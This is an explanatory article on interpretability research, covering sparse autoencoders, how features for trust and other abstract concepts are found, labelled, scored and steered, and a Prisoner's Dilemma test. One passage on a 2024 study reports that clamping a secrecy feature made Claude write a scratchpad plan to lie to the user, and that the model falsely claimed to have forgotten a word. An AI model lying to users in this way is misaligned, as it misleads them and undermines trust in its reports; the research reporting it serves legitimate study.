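# Searching for features that represent trust and other abstract concepts in language models

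## What a feature is, and what it would mean for one to represent trust

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its internal computations consist of numbers that nobody designed to be readable, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they mean. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that breaks the model's internal numbers into a large set of parts called features. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Arabic script or errors in computer code. Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to look for features that represent social concepts such as trust, cooperation, generosity and deception.

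A person, or more often another language model, gives a feature a short label after looking at the texts on which it activates most strongly. Calling something "the trust feature" is therefore a guess about what a direction in a space of numbers means, and the guess can be wrong. Trust is an awkward concept to guess about because the word can refer to a legal arrangement, a topic of conversation, a kind of situation, a judgement about a person or a way of behaving.

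### Activations, directions and mixed neurons

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which in a large model contains thousands of numbers. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in this space, so the further the arrow reaches along the "sadness" direction, the more strongly the model represents sadness at that token.

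Single neurons, each of which is one number in such a list, have proved a poor place to look for concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that browsers send to web servers. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things like this is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one is called monosemantic.

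The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different direction for each concept. Each direction is spread over many neurons and overlaps slightly with others. The overlap can be small because high-dimensional spaces have room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Most text involves only a few concepts at once (a sentence about Korean grammar is rarely also about web servers), so the overlap does little harm.

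This explanation is now in dispute. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence and that the tangled neurons in one famous image model came from flaws in its architecture and from weak tools. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. If this work is right, sparse autoencoders solve a smaller problem than their inventors thought, but a neuron labelled "trust" would still need the same checks as a feature with that label.

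### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation h, rewrites it as a long list of feature strengths f, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. The encoder does the rewriting:

f = ReLU(E h + b)

E is a matrix with one row per feature, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result f is the sparse code. The decoder does the rebuilding:

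ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, an arrow of length one in the same space as the activation, and c is another offset. The number of features, m, is much larger than the number of entries in h. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small across a great many activations (Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion):

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

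The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The constant λ sets the balance between them. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that without the penalty the network could copy its input without separating it into features. If the penalty is too large, the network throws away information. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths on each token.

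A toy case shows why this can work. Take activations of just two numbers and a dictionary of three features, with these directions:

- trust: (1, 0)
- money: (0, 1)
- weather: (−0.6, −0.8)

Suppose the encoder's rows are the same three directions and every offset is zero. If the model computes h = (2, 0), multiplying by each row gives 2, 0 and −1.2, ReLU turns these into the code (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), which is exactly h. If h = (−1.2, −1.6), the rows give −1.2, −1.6 and 2, the code is (0, 0, 2), and the decoder is again exact. Two numbers can therefore represent three concepts, but anyone watching only the first number in h would see 2 for trust and −1.2 for weather, and would conclude that it was polysemantic.

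The penalty is there because the same activation can be described in many ways. For example, the activation (2, 0) is 2 parts trust, but it is also 2.6 parts trust plus 0.8 parts money plus 1 part weather. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the short description and 0.44 for the long one, so training tends to produce the short one.

The scheme fails when trust and weather occur together. At strength 2 each, they sum to (0.8, −1.6). The encoder assigns each a strength of 0.8, so the rebuilt activation has only 40% of the right length. The average loss stays low if this combination is rare, but if it is common, the error pushes training toward different directions, which may not match the concepts a person had in mind.

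### Steering and probing

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it runs, then watching how the output changes:

h' = h + w·d

The number w is the steering strength, and a negative w moves the activation in the opposite direction. In the toy case, steering the money activation (0, 3) toward trust with w = 4 gives (4, 3), and the later layers use the result. Some researchers instead "clamp" a feature, fixing its strength at a value v whatever the text contains. This is the same equation with w = v − f, where f is the strength the feature would have had without clamping.

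A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether some concept is present. The researcher picks the concept, collects labelled texts and trains the classifier on the activations they produce. Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, did this with 1,400 first-person accounts of buying things, which readers had rated for trustworthiness. In three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, their best probes distinguished high-rated from low-rated accounts with 62 to 67% accuracy. Each figure is for the model's best-performing attention head (a small component within a layer), so it somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. The activations contain some information about perceived trustworthiness, but the probe alone cannot show that the model uses it for anything.

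*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. Whoever chooses the training texts for an ordinary probe fixes its label in advance, while a sparse autoencoder's feature is labeled after the feature is found.

Probes often work better than sparse autoencoders for a concept chosen in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which simple classifiers detected known concepts better than sparse autoencoders did, and plain prompting was better at steering. They think sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to list. Trust is a concept researchers already know to look for, so a search for trust features uses sparse autoencoders where their record is weakest. That record has been improving, however. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*,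 got two to three times better steering just by choosing features according to their effect on the output.

### The 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet

Most of the interest in features for abstract concepts goes back to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Sparse autoencoders had already worked on small models, but it was unclear whether they would work on a large one. The team trained three of them on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35% that the features did not capture. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never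 active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

To find features, the team mostly gave the model a prompt about a concept and looked at which features became active, sometimes using prompts without the concept to filter the results. They found features for people deceiving others, for secrecy, for biding one's time, for sycophantic praise, and for betrayal and friends turning on each other. Their published list of safety-relevant features has no entry for trust, though trust might not have been a single entry anyway. A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest, and a broad concept like trust could easily split the same way into separately labeled features.

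Clamping the features also changed the model's behaviour. With the secrecy feature clamped to five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote a plan in a scratchpad to lie to the user. In another experiment, the team asked the model to forget a word. Normally it claimed to have forgotten, which was false because the word was still in its context. When the team clamped a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum, or clamped one for openness and honesty, the model admitted that it could still see the word.

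Templeton and colleagues distinguished knowing about lies from being capable of lying, and both from actually lying. Human writing contains many stories of betrayal, so it would be strange if a model trained on it had no feature for betrayal. They also noted that features about dangerous AI became active when a person asked the model about itself, and suggested that the model might use such features while explaining that it is harmless. They said explicitly that the work did not show any of the features to be useful for safety.

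In one experiment, they had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and switched off the active features one at a time to see which mattered for the answer. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that mattered most. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between how active a feature was and how much it mattered was just 0.12. Two prompts are a small sample, but the result suggests that a feature's activity is a poor measure of its importance.

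*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer method, which trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but somebody still has to check whether they are true.

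### Five things a trust feature could follow

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) raises the same caution in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew which proposition it represented, the system might believe it, want it to be true or merely suppose it. Chalmers also observes that sycophancy is more of a disposition than a concept. A person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, so a feature that is active during sycophantic replies might track either the thought of sycophancy or the behavior itself.

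Trust divides along similar lines. A feature with "trust" in its label could be following any of five things.

| What the feature follows | Where it should be strong | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| The word "trust" | "The family trust owns the house." | Stays strong on the legal and financial senses; drops when a synonym replaces the word |
| Talk about trust | "Voters have lost faith in the courts." | Survives synonyms and translation; weak on the family trust, and weak when nobody raises the subject |
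| A situation that calls for trust | "She gave the stranger her house keys and left for the airport." | Needs no trust vocabulary; drops when a changed detail removes the risk |
| An estimate that someone is trustworthy | "He has repaid every loan on the day." | Moves with the evidence about the person while the situation stays the same |
| The model's own trusting behaviour | The model must choose how much money to hand to another player | Predicts the choice, and steering changes the choice while the estimate of the other player stays put |

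A feature's strongest examples often won't separate the top two rows, because most passages about trust contain the word. Researchers therefore have to write passages that do. The easiest test is probably the phrase "trust fund". If a feature is equally strong on "trust fund" and "I trust her", it represents the word, or at best a mixture, whatever its label. Negation is also useful, since "I don't trust him" contains the word and is about trust but expresses the opposite attitude.

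*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, is the closest existing template for the whole set of checks. It found a direction for each emotion by averaging activations over stories about that emotion, without a sparse autoencoder, but the same tests can be used on sparse autoencoder features. One test compared "feeling" an emotion with "not feeling" it. Early layers responded to the emotion word in both cases, but by the late layers the response to the negated version had fallen to near zero. A trust feature can likewise respond to the word in an early layer and to the meaning in a later one, so it matters which layer the feature comes from.

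To separate emotional situations from mentions of emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts that evoke an emotion without naming it, such as a message from someone whose dog died that morning. The matching directions responded. In another test, they varied only the dose in a prompt where a user reports feeling great after taking 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous at the higher dose. The "terrified" direction was stronger for the higher dose in late layers. The equivalent test for trust would describe a sale and vary only whether the buyer pays before or after delivery, because only a buyer who pays first has to trust the seller.

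The user in the Tylenol prompt is cheerful, so the "terrified" direction was tracking the danger rather than the speaker's mood. The model's estimate of trustworthiness must likewise be separated from the characters' trust in each other, which may be mistaken. For example, a fraud victim trusts the fraudster. If the text has already revealed the fraud, a feature for the model's own estimate should be weak at the fraudster's name, while a feature for talk about trust could be strong where the victim praises him. Yeo and colleagues found that joy and fairness were also easy to decode from their shopping stories, so a feature that looks like trustworthiness may partly be tracking general pleasantness. Testing it on sincere complaints and insincere praise would help to distinguish trustworthiness from pleasantness.

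Separating the estimate from the behaviour takes a decision with something at stake. Economists have a standard one, the trust game. The sender and the receiver each start with, say, $10. The sender passes on an amount x, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver returns whatever fraction r of the tripled sum they like. The sender's net gain is

x(3r − 1)

which is positive only if r is above one third. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured what language models expect r to be. They showed a model five past rounds, asked it to predict the fraction returned, used the prediction to generate five new rounds, and repeated this until the answers settled. The average among human players is 0.372, and of the 20 models they tested, GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution.

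That human average is only just above the break-even point. A sender who expects 0.372 gains about 12 cents on each dollar sent, and one who expects 0.30 loses 10 cents. If steering with a trust feature makes the model send more money, the feature might govern trusting behaviour, or it might equally have raised the model's forecast of r past one third, making it profitable to send more. Experimenters can test this by asking for the forecast separately under the same steering. If the forecast rises along with the amount sent, the feature looks like an estimate of trustworthiness. If only the amount sent rises, the feature more likely governs trusting behaviour, although generosity or a taste for risk would have the same effect. A version of the game in which the receiver cannot return any money checks for generosity, and a lottery with matching odds checks for a taste for risk.

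The decision to trust also has to be the model's own. Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion readings at the end of a user's message with those just before the assistant's reply, using prompts chosen so that the emotion should differ between the two points. The correlation was only 0.11. A trust feature that is strong while the model reads about a trusting user may therefore be a poor predictor of how the model will treat that user.

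A feature can fail a steering test and still detect the concept it is labelled with. Arad and colleagues scored features in two open models on how well they matched the tokens that activate them and on how well they promoted related tokens in the output. Few features scored high on both. Features in early layers mostly detected things in the input, and features with strong effects on the output were mostly in later layers. Steering with one feature that detected the word "primary" had no useful effect until the strength was very high, when the model wrote "school" over and over. A trust feature could similarly detect trust reliably in everything the model reads without affecting the model's choices. It would also be a mistake to conclude that a feature affects trusting behaviour only because steering with it makes the model use the word "trust" more often. The amount the model sends in the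 game could be unchanged.

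## How features are looked up and given names

A dictionary can contain millions of features, so a researcher who wants a trust feature usually starts by searching the labels for "trust". Any mistake in a label then carries over into the experiment.

### Writing a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that follows the usual steps. They ran a model over 10 million tokens of text, 256 tokens at a time, and recorded how strongly each feature was active on each token. For each feature, they picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it was active. They showed these to a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked it for a short description of the pattern. They estimated the price at $200 per million features.

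The sample of text limits what the pipeline can find. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, 15% of the features were never active in the sample, so there was nothing to base a label on. Paulo and colleagues also expect the pipeline to do badly on features that depend on long stretches of text, because its 32-token snippets are only a sentence or two long. A snippet that short can easily contain the word "trust", but it often won't show who is relying on whom and what they stand to lose.

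### Three trust features in GPT-2 small

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, covers every layer of GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use to test methods. At least three of its features have "trust" in their labels. Two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, each labeled all three features.

| Feature | Label by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Label by GPT-4o mini | Some of the tokens it promotes most |
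|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, no. 11017 | "words related to trust and confidence in various contexts" | "expressions related to trust" | trust, trusts, confidence, mistrust, distrust |
| Layer 5, no. 176 | "references to trust or trustworthiness" | "phrases concerning trust and reliability in information" | -worthiness, -worthy, trust, -fulness, -ees |
| Layer 5, no. 5846 | "phrases related to trust or reliability" | "instances of the word 'trusted' in various contexts" | trustworthy, trusted, intermediary, informant |

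The right-hand column comes from multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every possible next token. It shows which tokens the feature makes more likely, ignoring any effect of the layers in between.

The two labels for feature 5846 are competing hypotheses about what it represents. GPT-3.5 Turbo's label describes a feature for talk about trust, while GPT-4o mini's describes a feature for one word. The promoted tokens fit GPT-4o mini's narrower label fairly well, since "intermediary" and "informant" are nouns that might follow "trusted".

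Neuronpedia lists several word endings among the tokens that feature 176 promotes. Added to "trust", they form "trustworthiness", "trustworthy", "trustfulness" and "trustees". The simplest guess is that the feature is active on the token "trust" and helps the model finish the word. Trustees manage legal trusts, so the feature may well also be active in passages about inheritance, which neither label suggests.

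Feature 11017 is an easier case, a feature for a family of words. It comes from activations at the entrance to the model's first layer, where each activation contains only the token and its position. The feature therefore cannot distinguish "trust fund" from "I trust her", whatever its labels suggest about context. Neuronpedia also shows that it promotes "trust" much more strongly than "mistrust" and "distrust", which it promotes about equally.

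A keyword search hides all of these differences. Here is what a plain text search would return from these three features, depending on which model wrote the labels:

| Search term | Using GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels | Using GPT-4o mini's labels |
|---|---|---|
| trust | all three | all three |
| reliability | 5846 | 176 |
| confidence | 11017 | none |
| trustworthiness | 176 | none |
| distrust | none | none |

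A search for "reliability" finds a different feature depending on the labeller. A search for "trust" finds all three features, but doesn't show that one of them cannot respond to context. It also misses any feature whose label describes a trusting situation in other words, such as "lending belongings to a neighbour". Matching synonyms would help with differences in wording, but the search would still depend on accurate labels. A feature that the search finds may also fail to activate when trust is at stake, as happened in an experiment with the Prisoner's Dilemma.

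### Scoring a label

A label amounts to a prediction about where the feature will be active, so researchers can grade it on new text. The oldest method, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, is simulation. A language model receives the label and a new passage and guesses the feature's strength on every token. The score is the correlation between the guesses â and the true strengths a:

r = Σ(a − mean a)(â − mean â) / √[Σ(a − mean a)² · Σ(â − mean â)²]

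For example, suppose the four tokens "my trusted old friend" have true strengths of 0, 8, 0 and 0. A grader working from the label "phrases related to trust" might guess 0, 8, 0 and 4, because friends trust each other. That gives r = 0.87. A grader working from "the word 'trusted'" might guess 0, 4, 0 and 0, which gives r = 1 because correlation ignores the scale of the guesses.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues proposed five alternatives. They also had people rate 81 labels and compared these ratings with the scores from most of the methods.

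| Method | What it measures | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How well a model guesses the strength on each token | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether a model can tell which passages activate the feature | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether a model can tell if the right tokens in a passage are marked | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | Whether the label makes activating passages easier to predict | 0.34 |
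| Embedding | Whether activating passages are closer to the label in a text-similarity model | 0.32 |
| Intervention | Whether text produced under steering makes the label easier to guess | not compared |

Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. A label that picks out the right word but is wrong about the contexts that matter does well on fuzzing and worse on detection. A gap like this between the two scores would be a useful warning about a trust feature's label.

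Intervention scores tended to be slightly higher for features with low fuzzing scores. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words associated with reputation, but Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of the texts that activate it. Reputation is closely related to trust, but someone who judged features only by their activating texts would probably discard this one.

High scores can also be misleading. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random GPT-2 small features. In 91% of the activating passages, the software had cropped the text so that the feature's strongest token was in the middle. Chen then tried a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive passages) was 0.979, compared with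 0.838 for the language models that did the original grading with the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, but the rule still scores 0.880 if the marks on inactive passages are placed at random.

The labels still contain real information about the features. In the few cases where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely followed it. Chen also cut new passages at random points, which removes the shortcut, and had a commercial model do simulation on them. It scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

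Nearly meaningless features can also score well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports automatic interpretability scores of 0.87 for random baselines and 0.90 for fully trained sparse autoencoders. A score of 0.85 for a trust label is hard to interpret without knowing what shuffled labels and random features score on the same passages.

### Precision, recall and explicit mentions

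A single score also doesn't show whether a label is too broad or too narrow. Precision is how often the feature is active when the label predicts it will be, and recall is the share of the feature's active passages that the label predicts. The table below uses invented data to compare a broad label and a narrow label for a feature like 5846 on 100 passages.

| Kind of passage (invented data) | Passages | Feature active | "Trust or reliability" predicts active | "The word 'trusted'" predicts active |
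|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "trusted" | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Other trust vocabulary, such as "reliable" | 20 | 6 | 20 | 0 |
| Someone relies on another person, no trust vocabulary | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Anything else | 60 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 40 | 10 |

The broad label predicts activity in 40 passages and is correct for 16 of them, so its precision is 40%. Those 16 are among 20 active passages, so its recall is 80%. The narrow label has a precision of 90% and a recall of 45%. The labels describe very different features, but their balanced accuracies of 0.75 and 0.72 make them look about equally good.

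Precision also depends on how rare the feature is. In the invented table it is active in one passage in five, but the real feature 5846 is active on only 0.036% of tokens. Suppose a label correctly predicted every active token and wrongly predicted activity on just 1% of the others. Its precision on ordinary text would be

0.00036 / (0.00036 + 0.01 × 0.99964) ≈ 3.5%

A test set with equal numbers of active and inactive passages cannot show this. Paulo and colleagues used such a set, with 100 of each, to compare labelling methods.

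They found that labels written only from top-activating examples were good for ruling out inactive passages but missed more of the active ones, especially where the feature was only weakly active. Labels written from examples at all strengths scored higher on average, though some were too vague to mean much. A researcher who writes and tests labels using only the top examples would not notice the missed passages.

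The top examples for trust probably favour explicit mentions of the word, because passages are usually ranked by their single strongest token. The word "trusted" expresses the concept in one token, while a story about lending someone the house keys spreads it over several sentences. Tan, He and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *SAEScientist-Bench* with a feature for Portuguese. One Portuguese loanword in a control text, a vocabulary list, activated the feature at a strength of 5.56, while a full Portuguese sentence produced a steadier 2.96 per token. The list therefore ranked above the sentence when each was judged by its strongest token. Averaging the three strongest tokens in each text fixed the problem.

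Rankings also show only the passages where a feature is most strongly active. For example, a feature might activate at a strength of about 8 on 1,000 passages that contain the word "trusted", and at about 3 on 10,000 passages where someone relies on a stranger. The second group is ten times as large, but the feature's top ten examples will all contain the word. A model that labels the feature "instances of the word 'trusted'" from those examples will describe them correctly but miss most of the passages where the feature is active.

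### One concept, several features

A concept often has more than one feature. The "San Francisco" feature that became eleven features in a larger dictionary is an example of feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had already shown this in 2023 by training dictionaries of different sizes on the same small model. The small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three: one mainly for the digits, one mainly for the letters, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. If trust splits like this, a researcher who steers with a feature for trust in institutions would be testing only that part of the concept.

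Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features that mark the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always known. They found a feature that was active on words beginning with S, with some exceptions such as "short". A separate feature for the word "short" represented its first letter instead.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose the model has a trust direction (1, 0) and a legal direction (0, 1), and the legal direction only appears with trust, on words like "trustee". The activation for "trustee" is then (1, 1). With one feature per direction, rebuilding this activation requires a total strength of 2. A single feature pointing along (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds it with a strength of 1.41, which cuts the penalty by about 30%. An encoder can keep the trust feature from also firing on "trustee" by giving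 it the row (1, −1), which yields 1 on plain "trust" and 0 on "trustee". The trust feature then looks clean in its top examples but has unexplained gaps elsewhere.

Larger dictionaries may make splitting and absorption worse. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The larger dictionary preserved the model's performance less consistently on the outputs of the attention layers. The researchers suggest splitting and absorption as possible reasons, but did not test this directly.

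Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) took activations from Llama 3.1 8B for texts that differed only in a temperature, an age, a colour or a day of the week. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions also changed smoothly.

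To see how a sparse autoencoder represents manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial data by mixing known manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, with about four active features' worth of structure in each data point. A dictionary of 512 features worked best when it could use about four at a time. A small group of features then covered each manifold together. When the dictionary could use many more at a time, the features covering each manifold were redundant and overlapping, and no single feature had a clear meaning. They found a similar mixture in the dictionaries of real models, and argue that labelling such features one at a time can give them meanings they don't have.

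Trust ranges from suspicion to complete faith, so it could plausibly be represented this way. If it is organised like temperature, one feature might cover wariness and another blind faith, and a search for the single best trust feature would find only part of that range.

### Better labels

One fix is to base a feature's label on how the feature changes the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two versions of this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. The version that takes less compute gives a language model the tokens the feature promotes, as in the GPT-2 table above. The other turns the feature up on 32 random prompts and records which tokens become more likely.

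Each label was tested on both the input side and the output side. For the input side, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output side, a judge saw three sets of text, one generated while steering with the feature and two generated while steering with random features, and had to pick the set that matched the label, which random guessing would get right 33% of the time.

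For residual stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the usual labels, which are based on activating texts, passed the output test 49% of the time, while labels based on promoted tokens passed 56.5% of the time. The usual labels did better on the input test. Combining both kinds of evidence beat the best single method by 6 to 10% on both tests, but the combined labels still failed about a third of the time.

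Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features that passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, the labels complemented each other in some way. One feature was active on text about business competition and promoted words about war, which makes sense for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A search for "war" in ordinary labels would miss this feature. Some trust features may be hidden in the same way behind labels about contracts or friendship.

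In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) look only at the weights, without using example texts or a labelling model. They found a trust feature in Gemma 2 9B this way, number 2250 at layer 27, which promotes tokens including "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". In their tests on Gemma and Llama, switching off a selected feature changed the score of its top token more than switching off a comparison feature did in at least 88% of pairs. However, they select only features whose promoted tokens are spelled alike. The method is therefore good at finding features for word families, but it would tend to reject a feature for relying on strangers, because the words it promotes would have little spelling in common.

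The other main way to fix labels is to test and revise them. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model propose several labels for a feature, write new texts that should activate the feature if a label is right, measure the activation, and then accept, reject or refine each label. In one case, the original label described English contractions ending in "n't", but the feature activated only on "can't", not on "won't" or "don't". In another, a feature for locks in computer code did not activate on "He turned the lock on the door."

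Han and colleagues compared their labels with Neuronpedia's on three models. At layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B, their labels scored 0.80 on generative accuracy, which measures how reliably text written from the label activates the feature, while Neuronpedia's scored 0.30. The difference was smaller for predicting the feature's activity on other text, where their labels scored 0.70 and Neuronpedia's 0.65. Across layers, the gains were large in generative accuracy and mostly small in prediction. Han and colleagues tested only 10 features per layer, so the figures could easily change with a larger sample.

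The choice of counterexamples also matters. A text about volcanoes is useless for testing a trust label, because almost any label would correctly predict that the feature is inactive. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select sentences that are similar to the activating ones but leave the feature inactive, and report that these expose biases in existing labelling methods. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains the labelling model on measured activations, so that it learns to prefer labels that separate texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. On Llama 3.1 8B, the version trained only to imitate existing labels scored worst on all three measures.

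### AI agents as feature hunters

A researcher can also search without labels, using texts about the concept, as the Claude 3 Sonnet team did. Tan and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do this on their own. An agent gets a concept and a dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B. It writes texts with and without the concept, checks which features activate, and eventually submits one feature. Their benchmark has 20 tasks, with concepts such as Portuguese, cats, tax filings and clinical symptoms.

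Each submission gets three scores. Rank measures how prominent the feature is among all features when the concept is present, compared with a feature that experts chose. Selectivity measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from misleading controls, such as English texts about Portuguese. Steering measures how much more the concept appears in the output when the feature is turned up than with no steering or with steering in a random direction.

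| | Expert's feature | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 100 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Selectivity | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |
| Overall | 85.6 | 65.8 (Kimi K3) |

The agents nearly matched the experts at finding features that detect a concept, but were much worse at finding features that produce it. Even the experts' features scored only 57.8 on steering, so the difficulty is partly in the features themselves. Overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with a general index of model ability, which suggests that stronger models will do better.

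Some of the agents' work was careful. Claude Opus 5 was looking for a cat feature and found a candidate with a strength of 33 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" and got 44, and "Catalytic converter" and got 25. The candidate was detecting the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it. A trust feature needs the same check with "trust fund" or "antitrust".

In other cases, an agent designed the right test but misread the result. GLM-5.2 wrote a patient history without symptoms as a control for a clinical symptom feature. The feature's strength on it was 70, which should have ruled the feature out, but the agent treated this as negligible and submitted the feature anyway. On the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature that had been stronger on the agent's English control than on the Portuguese original. Such errors would presumably be more common with abstract concepts,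 because it is less obvious which texts count as examples of trust than which texts are in Portuguese.

### Do natural language autoencoders solve the naming problem?

In 2026 Neuronpedia added natural language autoencoders, a method by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that describes an activation in sentences. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* page covers one layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. A user enters a conversation, selects a token and gets a description of the activation at that token.

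This helps with part of the problem because each description is specific to one token in one context, so nobody has to find a few words that fit every use of a feature. A sentence can also distinguish "the customer trusts the seller" from "the seller is not trustworthy", which a label such as "references to trust" cannot do. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible.

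The method describes a whole activation, which usually contains many active features, so it does not name individual features. A researcher could collect descriptions at every token where one trust feature is active and look for what they share, but the result would be another label inferred from examples. If the researcher used only the tokens where the feature is most active, the label would have the same bias toward the word "trust".

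*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to naming features directly. It inserts a single feature's direction into a language model's activations and trains the model's later layers to describe the feature in words. The trained model can describe features outside its training set, including features from other dictionaries and, with a small added component, from other models. It doesn't need top-activating examples, which removes one source of bias toward explicit mentions.

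## A trust feature that stayed silent in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In 2025 a researcher tested a trust feature in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game often used to study cooperation. The feature comes from Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and is active mostly on mentions of trust. It was not active on the text of the game, and steering with it hardly changed how often the model cooperated. Steering with some other features, including one for sacrifice, changed the model's choices a great deal.

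### The game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The researcher presented it to the models as a choice between two investment projects, where "project green" meant cooperating and "project blue" meant defecting.

| | Partner chooses green | Partner chooses blue |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses green | $5 each | Player gets $0, partner gets $7 |
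| Player chooses blue | Player gets $7, partner gets $0 | $3 each |

Choosing blue always pays the player more than choosing green. It pays $7 instead of $5 if the partner chooses green, and $3 instead of $0 if the partner chooses blue. But if both players choose blue for this reason, they get $3 each, when they would have got $5 each by both choosing green.

Trusting the partner doesn't change this in a single round. If the partner chooses green with probability p, a player's average earnings are:

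- green: 5p
- blue: 7p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 4p

Choosing Blue earns an expected 3 − p dollars more than cooperating, where p is the probability that the partner cooperates. The difference is $2 even when the partner is certain to cooperate. In the trust game, however, a sender who expects a high enough return has a financial reason to trust.

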